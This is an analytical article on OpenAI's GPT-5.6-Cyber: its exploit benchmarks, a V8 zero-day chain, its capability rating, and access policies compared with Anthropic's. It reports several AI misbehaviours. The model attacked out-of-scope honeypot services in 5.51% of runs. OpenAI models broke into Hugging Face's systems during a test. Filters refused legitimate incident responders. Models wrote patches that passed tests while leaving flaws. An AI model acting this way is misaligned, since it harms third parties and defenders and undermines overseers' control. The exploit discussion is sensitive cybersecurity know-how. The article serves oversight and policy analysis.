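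OpenAI did not describe the training data, the amount of training or how it rewarded good work, and it did not list the requests it wanted the model to keep refusing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model learned techniques that Sol lacks or mostly learned to persist with techniques Sol already had. OpenAI gave one clue in a footnote to the August announcement, where it noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol and so uses more tokens. Longer reasoning can help with hard problems, but customers pay for the extra tokens.

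OpenAI promised a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber "at a later date", which should have filled some of these gaps, but no card seems to have appeared by early December. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November announcement of the model's successor, links to a card for the successor.

In November, OpenAI published one more result for GPT-5.6-Cyber, from a test of whether the model stays within its assigned task. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, describes the test, ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the July break-in at Hugging Face. The model gets a difficult assignment surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into, and attacking any of those services counts as going out of scope. Without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of scope in 5.51% of the graded runs.

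Because OpenAI designed the test to tempt the model, the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. Still, customers had been using the model for almost three months by the time of the August announcement. In it, OpenAI gave them general advice on isolating agents, monitoring them and limiting their scope, but no figure for how often this model strayed. OpenAI also said it was prioritising alignment training for upcoming Daybreak releases, which suggests that it saw room for improvement in this one.

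### ExploitGym: from a crash to a working exploit

ExploitGym starts with known flaws. Suppose one is the missing size check in the photo program from the earlier example. The model gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and a picture that crashes the program. It must turn the crash into an exploit that runs unauthorized commands. To prove it has succeeded, it must retrieve a secret string, or flag, that it cannot reach legitimately.

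*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks built from real flaws: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The academic members of the team designed the test, while staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task.

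A second AI agent read the record of each run that captured the flag to check that the model had used the flaw it was given, rather than a different, easier one. When experts labelled 58 of these runs by hand, one of the two judging agents agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks under these rules, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157. By the paper's estimates, GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, including failures, which works out to roughly $260 per working exploit.

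In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. This is the best published evidence that the specialised training improved the model's ability to exploit flaws, but there are two reasons for caution.

The main ExploitGym scores come from tests with standard defences switched off. One such defence shuffles where a program keeps its code and data, so that an attacker can't predict their locations. When Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with the defences on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21 and Mythos Preview's from 157 to 45. OpenAI seems to have left at least some defences off too, since it described ExploitBench, another of its tests, as harder partly because more protections stay on. A high ExploitGym score is therefore a poor guide to how often the model could break into an up-to-date computer.

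The other difficulty is that a refusal counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks in the original study, even though Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's trusted access scheme to remove its filters. A model trained to refuse less can score higher without learning anything new about exploits. OpenAI did not say how many tasks Sol refused, so some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead may come from refusing less often.

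Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters turned back on. None of its attempts succeeded, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. GPT-5.5 itself would attempt most of these tasks, so the filters were the main obstacle, whereas they were not for Sol in OpenAI's completion-rate test. A tier like Daybreak Blue should help most with this kind of work.

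### Why 39.5% and 32.1% do not show a decline

OpenAI's published ExploitGym scores seem to show a decline from GPT-5.5-Cyber to its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives the company's June figure for GPT-5.5-Cyber as 39.5%, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the November figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber as 32.1%.

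| When published | Who ran the test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% (120 of 898) |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |

The June and November scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI said in August that it had run all its ExploitGym evaluations on a "new internal implementation", in isolated environments with strict monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It tested both Cyber models on that version, and the newer one scored higher. If the 32.1% comes from the same version, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored less than 32.1% on it, so the change of set-up alone lowered the older model's score by more than seven percentage points.

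OpenAI did not say which part of the change lowered the scores. An isolated agent may have fewer tools or no way to look things up, and a monitor may stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems a few weeks earlier, so it may well have accepted lower scores in return for tighter control.

OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 was almost twice the one in the original study, which shows how much the set-up can matter. The scoring rule could account for much of the gap. In the study, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, or 23.4% of the total, but 90 did not count because the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. The time limit matters too. When Wang and colleagues let Mythos Preview run for six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

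Scores can be reliably compared only when the same people ran the same tests in the same way. In comparisons of this kind, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5 in June, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber in August.

### Finding new flaws and writing them up

OpenAI also ran two internal tests in which the model has to find a flaw, rather than being given one as in ExploitGym. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one test and worse on the other.

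In the first test, OpenAI gives the model the current release of an open-source project and asks for proofs of concept with the greatest possible impact, along with a technical write-up. The score depends on how serious the findings are, how good the write-up is and whether the model has judged the severity correctly. Severity matters to maintainers because a model that calls every crash critical would waste a great deal of their time. A picture that only crashes the photo program takes the website down until somebody restarts it, but one that lets a stranger run commands on the server needs the maintainer's immediate attention.

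GPT-5.6-Cyber, used through Red, beat Sol, used through Blue. OpenAI attributed this to the model's specialised training, which the test closely matches. The company did not say how many projects it used or who decided how severe each finding really was. Such findings are hard to grade because there are no reference answers for previously unknown flaws.

The second test, Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing, gives the model a project with at least one known flaw and an open-ended instruction to look for vulnerabilities. The model earns points for severe findings, whether known or new, for a working proof of concept and for a good report. Both GPT-5.6 models did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. OpenAI believes this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

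That explanation is plausible, though it is odd that a model that reasons at greater length would write shorter final reports. OpenAI could have checked it by scoring the findings and the reports separately. If Sol's lead disappeared when only the findings counted, a customer could fix the problem by asking for a fuller report or by having Sol write up what GPT-5.6-Cyber found. If Sol still led, GPT-5.6-Cyber would be worse at some part of the search itself, and better prompting might not help.

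The maintainer of the photo program has to reproduce a flaw before she can fix it, and she may be doing this in her spare time. If a report leaves out the affected version or the conditions for the crash, she could spend an evening working them out.

### ExploitBench and the 300-turn limit

GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower than Sol on ExploitBench, which covers only V8. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known V8 flaws and leaves on all the defences that protect the engine in ordinary use. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use at the time, which suggests how difficult they are to exploit.

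The model starts with a short description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it but, unlike in ExploitGym, no input that triggers the flaw. In the photo program example, the model could compare the old and new versions, notice the added size check and work out what was wrong. OpenAI described this as less information than ExploitGym provides, although ExploitGym normally does not include the patch.

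Lee and Brumley also record partial progress. They divide the work into 16 steps, from reaching the repaired code and causing a crash, through gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox, to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each step by experiment instead of relying on another AI model's judgment. In their May results, public models routinely caused crashes, but GPT-5.5 was the only one of them to get past the sandbox, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, completed the last step on 18 of the 41 flaws. By the summer, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview with about a third as many output tokens.

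A model has 300 turns per flaw, and each turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley preferred a turn limit because a spending limit would favour models from cheap providers and a time limit would favour models on fast servers.

With a limit of 300 turns, Sol through Daybreak Blue performed best and used tokens more efficiently. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. The limit does not restrict how long a model reasons within a turn, so GPT-5.6-Cyber's longer reasoning should not have directly hurt its results. The model probably takes more turns than Sol to reach the same point, and some of its exploits may have been unfinished at turn 300. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the gap only narrowed with the higher limit.

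If the score counts completed exploits, each of the 41 flaws is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a small lead could amount to only one or two flaws. It is also hard to say why the specialised model should score higher on ExploitGym but lower here, because the tests differ in their software, defences, starting information and limits. The extra training may have helped most with the programs and kernels that make up four-fifths of ExploitGym and done little for V8. A browser security team might do well to try Sol first, which it can get with Blue alone.

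### The missing check in Chrome

GPT-5.6-Cyber nevertheless made its best-documented discovery in V8. When a web page runs the same piece of JavaScript repeatedly, V8's optimising compiler translates it into faster machine instructions. These are faster partly because the compiler leaves out safety checks that its analysis has found unnecessary. If that analysis is wrong, the compiler leaves out a check that the code needs.

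If a page has a list of ten items and requests one by number, V8 should check that the number refers to one of the ten. In the flaw that Google catalogued as CVE-2026-15903, the compiler wrongly skipped a different check while converting values to whole numbers, so a value that should have counted as undefined could become an unexpectedly large number. The compiler could then treat this number as a valid position in the list and omit the bounds check too. This would let the page read or overwrite memory that belonged to other objects, the same kind of damage that the oversized picture did in the photo program, where a programmer had forgotten the check.

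MITRE's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), the official record, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and lists Chrome versions before 150.0.7871.128 as affected. An attacker who got somebody to open a specially made web page could run code "inside a sandbox". On 23 July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed no known exploitation.

V8 keeps JavaScript objects in an area of memory called the heap, which it surrounds with a *heap sandbox*. Objects inside the sandbox refer to entries in a limited table instead of holding ordinary memory addresses, which could lead anywhere in the program. An attacker who corrupts an object can do a lot of damage within the sandbox but cannot simply point the object at the rest of the program's memory. Getting there generally requires a second flaw, in the sandbox itself, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found one of those too.

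An attacker who has escaped the heap sandbox must still escape Chrome's outer sandbox to take over the computer. OpenAI's diagram of the chain ends before that step.

Google repaired the first flaw in July, but it is less clear whether it has repaired the second. OpenAI wrote that its researchers had reported both, but described a fix for only one "vulnerability", with one catalogue number. The Next Web applied that number to both flaws, while Jungco reported that Google had fixed one of the two. The official record supports Jungco, because it describes a single fault that lets a page read and write out of bounds and does not mention an escape from the heap sandbox. Google may have repaired the second flaw separately or without a catalogue number. The first repair breaks this chain, but if the second flaw remains unrepaired, an attacker with a different way to corrupt memory could still use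 it to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI said it did this research after GPT-5.6-Cyber finished training, and Google reserved the catalogue number on 15 July, so the model was probably complete by then. That was less than a week after the date of Sol's system card and nearly four weeks before GPT-5.6-Cyber's release.

### Unnamed flaws in phones, a database and a kernel

OpenAI listed three other groups of findings in August:

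- At least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, including a chain that lets an untrusted app gain higher permissions on the phone.
- Three critical flaws in a popular database, including a way to run code on it remotely.
- More than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that can lead to privilege escalation.

OpenAI did not name the affected products, which is normal while maintainers are still working on repairs. It said it was disclosing and fixing the flaws with Daybreak partners and open-source developers. But it also published no catalogue numbers for the flaws, so nobody outside that process could match a later security update to a flaw on the list. So far, the Chrome flaw is the only one of these discoveries with a public record.

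The kernel figure is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI wrote that the flaws "can lead to" privilege escalation, which does not mean that the model built more than 400 working exploits. The ExploitGym results give some reason for caution, because GPT-5.5 exploited only 22 of the 193 kernel flaws in that test, although some of the rest may not have been exploitable. An attacker would also need some access to the machine before using any of the flaws OpenAI reported.

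Even if only a tenth of the 400 turned out to be serious, somebody would have to repair 40 flaws in a single kernel. AI models are less reliable at repairing flaws than at finding them. The Hacker News cites research by the security company 1Password in which models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for known flaws. On average, 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved, 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. The research did not test GPT-5.6-Cyber, and none of OpenAI's four August tests required the model to write a patch.

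It is also unclear how much the specialised training contributed to this list. In July, Irregular, the outside laboratory, had used plain Sol to find zero-days in a popular database and in several phones. To show what the training added, OpenAI would have had to run both models on the same software for the same length of time.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, an early customer and OpenAI partner, said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to do over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose which comments to publish. Atkinson also credited the reduction in refusals, so his account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater ability.

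### A High rating three days after the Astra notice

On 10 August, three days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it had trained to build exploit chains. The same policy applied to both models, and it allowed the release because OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6-Cyber beforehand and concluded that it reached High but not Critical, like Sol. OpenAI said the model had improved on some of the specialised tasks it was directly trained for, but not by enough to reach Critical. It also said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

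Under the Preparedness Framework, a model's capability rating doesn't depend on how many people have access to it, but a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it outside the company. Red's vetting is one of those safeguards. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it explained the apparent reversal by saying that the framework governs how capable a model is and not who gets to use it.

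GPT-5.6-Cyber is almost certainly at least High. Sol had already reached that level, and the discovery of two V8 flaws that work together is a good example of what the definition covers. The claim that the model falls short of Critical is harder to check.

Several results support OpenAI. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a specialised version of Sol, and Irregular found that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets and had trouble staying on track in long tasks. On ExploitBench, which has the more realistic defences, GPT-5.6-Cyber did not beat Sol despite its extra training. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also suggests a wide gap between Sol and Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, and Sol solved 34. GPT-5.6-Cyber would have needed a very large improvement on Sol to match Astra.

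The discoveries, however, suggest that GPT-5.6-Cyber may be closer to Critical. In July, OpenAI's main evidence that Sol was below Critical was that it had never produced a complete exploit chain against well-defended software. A month later, the company was advertising a chain of two zero-days in V8, which is among the best-defended software, and another in a mobile operating system. A Critical model could develop zero-day exploits in hardened, critical systems without human intervention, and browsers, phones and kernels seem to be systems of that kind.

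GPT-5.6-Cyber probably falls short of that description because people were involved in the work. OpenAI wrote that it "used" the model to investigate V8 and that its researchers validated the findings. If those researchers also picked the promising leads and helped the model when it got stuck, a High rating fits well. If they only started the runs and checked the results at the end, the model was much closer to Critical than the rating implies. OpenAI did not say how much the researchers did, or how many of the findings the model had turned into working exploits.

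According to Riley, OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical even though neither got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenge set. Weakness against the hardest targets therefore would not rule out a Critical rating either.

High still seems the more likely rating, mainly because of the gap between Sol and Astra in Irregular's tests. But those results are for models related to GPT-5.6-Cyber, not for GPT-5.6-Cyber itself. OpenAI had a more direct test available in VulnLMP, the open-ended search for flaws in real software that it had used to judge Sol, but it published no VulnLMP result for GPT-5.6-Cyber with the launch. How many chains the model completed in that test, and how often a person had to step in, would be much better evidence for the rating.

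## The dispute over granting access by identity

OpenAI tries to control the danger of a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber partly by choosing who may use it. It argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, and it wants to use objective checks, such as proof of identity, to separate defenders from attackers.

OpenAI also thinks defenders need a head start. In August, it wrote that they had "a narrowing window to prepare" before attackers used AI on a large scale. It acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carried extra risks, from dishonest users and from the models' own misbehaviour, but judged broad access for defenders important enough to accept those risks. A head start only helps if defenders use it to repair their software and attackers can't get equally good models elsewhere.

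Anthropic at first gave far fewer people access to its best model. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and the developer Simon Willison thought too many defenders lacked access.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

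Anthropic believed that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It wanted better safeguards against the most dangerous outputs before releasing a model of this class to everyone.

OpenAI selected participants mostly by asking defenders to prove who they were, while Anthropic looked at how much damage an attack on their software would do. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An independent researcher with a passport and a good record could join OpenAI's programme in April, but had no obvious way to join Glasswing.

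Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck drew the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic differently in SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). He thought OpenAI was treating its cyber models like forensic tools, which vendors sell only to vetted professionals, and that Anthropic was relying more on the model's own restraint. His view is hard to reconcile with the access figures, since OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of people that week and Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations.

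On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. They came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's ENISA also got access. Even so, Anthropic expected "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

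A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, which passes some high-risk security requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In August it let business customers run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside its code-scanning product Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

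On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had loosened restrictions on Anthropic's less capable models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the rules and a test in which the model attempted multi-stage attacks.

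| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Result in 50 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Critical infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Filters blocked 46 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also authorised penetration testing, but not deploying ransomware or damaging physical systems | Filters blocked none; the model completed 34 |
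| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank networks | The widest range, with the fewest blocks | Not reported |

Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days and takes a few weeks to answer those for Red Team Access. It reviews Specialized Access applicants together with the US government, and it moved existing Glasswing members into that tier.

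The filters blocked the public model on the first prompt every time. With Red Team Access, the model succeeded as often as it did with no safeguards, so on this test Anthropic could lift the model's restrictions by changing its filters, but OpenAI had to train a separate model for Daybreak Red. Every task in Anthropic's test was an attack, so the test didn't measure how often Defense Access would interrupt a hospital's staff while they were cleaning up after a break-in.

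These rules still broadly apply in December, when the newest model on offer is Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires the company by default to keep customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, much like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Until that system is ready, eligible customers who already have zero data retention can keep it.

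In six months, Anthropic went from a list of partners it had chosen to tiers that defenders apply for, and its first two tiers closely resemble Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By November, neither company was accepting new applications from individuals for the tier that covers penetration testing. The convergence suggests that a short list of partners left out too many people who had software to defend, though both companies also had a commercial reason to widen access.

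### The investigators whom the models refused

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze. The team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

To do that, the team had to paste large amounts of the intruder's commands and exploit code into a model. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

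The team turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The team used it to do in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the intruder's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. This weakens a popular account in which Hugging Face couldn't turn to OpenAI's models for help against an attack by OpenAI's models, a situation Willison (2026) found infuriating in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Hugging Face never said that it had asked OpenAI's models. Daybreak Blue might have given its investigators another model to try, but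 it could not have removed the filters on Claude.

The refusals support OpenAI's argument that a filter needs information about the user, since no one could tell from the log whether the person submitting it was the victim.

But OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes for this. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had been running since February, and Anthropic's verification programme had been reducing the blocks on Opus since the spring. Hugging Face did not say whether it had applied to either before the break-in.

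Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its position was milder than many of the comments on the case.

Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, contrasted an attacking agent that had no usage restrictions with investigators whom the filters had blocked, in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. He was right about the investigators, but the attacker is a poor example of what criminals can do because it was a laboratory's own set of models, including an unreleased one, with refusals turned down for a test. The case shows that an open-weight model was good enough to analyse an attack, but not that one could have carried it out.

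### Wider access and open-weight models

After OpenAI admitted responsibility, Delangue said in a statement that Axios published that AI safety needed "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI also says it wants to supply defenders everywhere, but they disagree over how to establish who is a defender. OpenAI runs checks, which some honest people fail or never hear about. An open-weight model needs no checks, so any defender or attacker with the hardware can use it. Delangue's company hosts open models, so it benefits when people use them.

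When Anthropic announced Glasswing in the spring, Willison thought limiting Mythos to a few partners sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. By July he was worried that the restrictions were making people less safe. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2, Kimi 3 and Qwen 3.8 Max appeared to have no comparable limits, and he thought users could probably train away any that existed. Meanwhile, Claude Fable 5 refused to proofread his article about the incident and redirected his request to a weaker model.

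The two views are compatible. Restricting a model only prevents attacks that attackers can't already carry out with a downloadable one. In April, few if any downloadable models came close to Mythos, so restricting it delayed attackers. As open-weight models improve, the same restriction stops fewer attackers but still inconveniences defenders.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. It could last longer for the strongest models, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep improving theirs too.

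Attackers may not need the strongest models for much of their work. Google's threat researchers found that exploitation rose during 2026 because attackers quickly turned dangerous flaws into working exploits, rather than because of a surge in new zero-days. One of the researchers, Kelli Vanderlee, said attackers may have found it easier to have AI compare software versions and study patches than to look for unknown flaws (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*).

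Since a patch shows where the flaw is, a mediocre model with no restrictions may be enough to exploit it. Vetting the users of GPT-5.6-Cyber does little to prevent such attacks. Vetting is more useful against someone who wants a new exploit chain for a well-defended browser, because far fewer models can build one.

### Stolen accounts, small teams and favoured vendors

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SecureWorld that checking identity was reasonable but "collapses entirely" against an AI agent that already has valid credentials inside a network. OpenAI's hardware keys address part of this problem, but they don't stop an intruder who controls an approved analyst's laptop after the analyst has signed in, so OpenAI has to detect that misuse through monitoring. It is hard to say how well this works because there is little public evidence about how often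 people steal or abuse approved accounts.

Another objection is that small organisations lose out. In May, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its rules amid such pressure to let Glasswing members share important findings with outsiders. The change let small companies hear about flaws that large ones had found, but it did not let them search their own code with Mythos.

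Both companies have since widened access. A municipal utility or a regional hospital can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and a shop can hire one of OpenAI's partners without applying. Independent penetration testers are probably now in the weakest position, because they have to join an organisation before they can apply for the tier that suits their work.

They could follow Hugging Face's advice and run an open-weight model themselves, if they can afford the hardware. In a comment on the company's account of the incident, one reader asked whether a small firm without a server full of expensive graphics processors could do the same kind of analysis. Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small AI computers of that name, could run GLM-5.2 well enough.

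Defenders outside the United States may lose access even after they are approved. In June the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign utility that had passed every check could have lost the model through no fault of its own. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 in that way. Of the arguments for open models, this seems the hardest for OpenAI or Anthropic to answer, because neither controls what the government does.

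The commercial objection is about who gets the models first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of Glasswing in April and appeared on OpenAI's list of Daybreak partners in August. A smaller competitor outside Glasswing could not apply for full Mythos access until October.

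OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that large vendors pass the benefits on to thousands of customers who would never qualify for access themselves. Access has also become cheaper, and large vendors' advantage has shrunk since the spring. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a conflict of interest that lower prices don't remove. OpenAI sells Codex Security and Anthropic sells Claude Security, so each decides on applications from firms that may be its competitors. Because OpenAI keeps its suitability checks private, a rejected firm can't easily tell whether it failed on safety grounds.

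### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

"Finding bugs is very different from fixing bugs," Tim Mackey of Black Duck told SecureWorld in April. Marcus Fowler, who runs Darktrace Federal, explained that someone has to write, test and install each patch, often with few staff and on systems that can't be switched off. Unless that work speeds up, giving more defenders better models mainly produces longer lists of unrepaired flaws.

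OpenAI set up Patch the Planet in June to help with the repairs. Models look for flaws in open-source projects, and experts from the security firm Trail of Bits and elsewhere confirm the findings, write and test patches, and coordinate disclosure, while the maintainers decide what to accept. In August, OpenAI reported 858 findings in 41 projects. The programme had produced 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143, or one accepted patch for every six findings.

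The closest comparison is the part of Glasswing in which Anthropic itself reports flaws to open-source projects. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger that tracks individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. As of 2 November, Anthropic had listed 7,349 of 37,966 findings in the ledger. It had marked only 217 as fixed, and another 4,866 were with maintainers.

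KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of Garrity's work, found that the figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. Anthropic's dashboard showed that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, including some fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report.

| | Patch the Planet, August 2026 | Anthropic's open-source reports, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 858 | 37,966 |
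| Projects | 41 | 680 that had received reports |
| Fixes | 143 accepted by maintainers | 629 released by maintainers |
| Fixes as a share of findings | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Fixes per project | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Anthropic had far more fixes, but Patch the Planet had a much higher fix rate. Part of the gap in rates comes from what each company counts. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 5,087 of its findings, and they had fixed 12.4% of those. That is close to Patch the Planet's 16.7%, although OpenAI's 858 findings may also include some that nobody had confirmed or reported. OpenAI also counts patches that maintainers have accepted but may not have released.

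Fixes per project are probably a better guide. Patch the Planet had almost four times as many, as one would expect if experts bring a finished patch along with a bug report. Doing the same for all 680 projects on Anthropic's list would be expensive, and OpenAI may have chosen projects whose maintainers were keen to take part.

Both sets of figures are incomplete. The ledger omits any repairs that Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products with Mythos. Anthropic's survey of some Glasswing partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Todd points out that fewer than half of those partners disclosed how many they had patched.

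The trend in the ledger is still discouraging. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger in early September and early November. In those two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600, which Garrity attributes to other people finding and fixing the flaws while the reports were pending. If so, attackers could have found some of them too. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial reason to criticize a rival source. Anthropic also updates the ledger only in occasional batches, so the count of fixes may be out of date.

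Human review is the bottleneck both for those who find software flaws and for those who maintain the software. Anthropic said in October that its scans of open-source software had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. It sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking.

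Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 made public by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine had not yet been assessed. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what the project called an "avalanche". Attackers can therefore read any correct report of low or medium severity as soon as the maintainers can.

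AI can also write the patches, but not reliably enough to work alone. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that models in the 1Password tests often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. In the photo program, such a patch might reject the one picture in the bug report but still accept others with a false size. The researchers recommend close supervision by engineers who know the code, but open-source projects lack such engineers.

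Even well-funded companies need time to fix security flaws. Google had fixed the first of the two V8 flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found, but OpenAI's programme page lists the second as still under coordinated disclosure.

Across the industry, people are reporting flaws at a record rate. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new catalogue entries in 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching caused most of the increase. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) also reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

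The share that some people find reassuring now applies to a much larger number of flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would use about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and about 1,400 of those from 2026 so far. Google counts exploited flaws far more narrowly, but its figures also rose. According to Greig, its researchers recorded 141 by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Defenders have more urgent repairs to make than a year ago, and they have to find them in a list twice as long.

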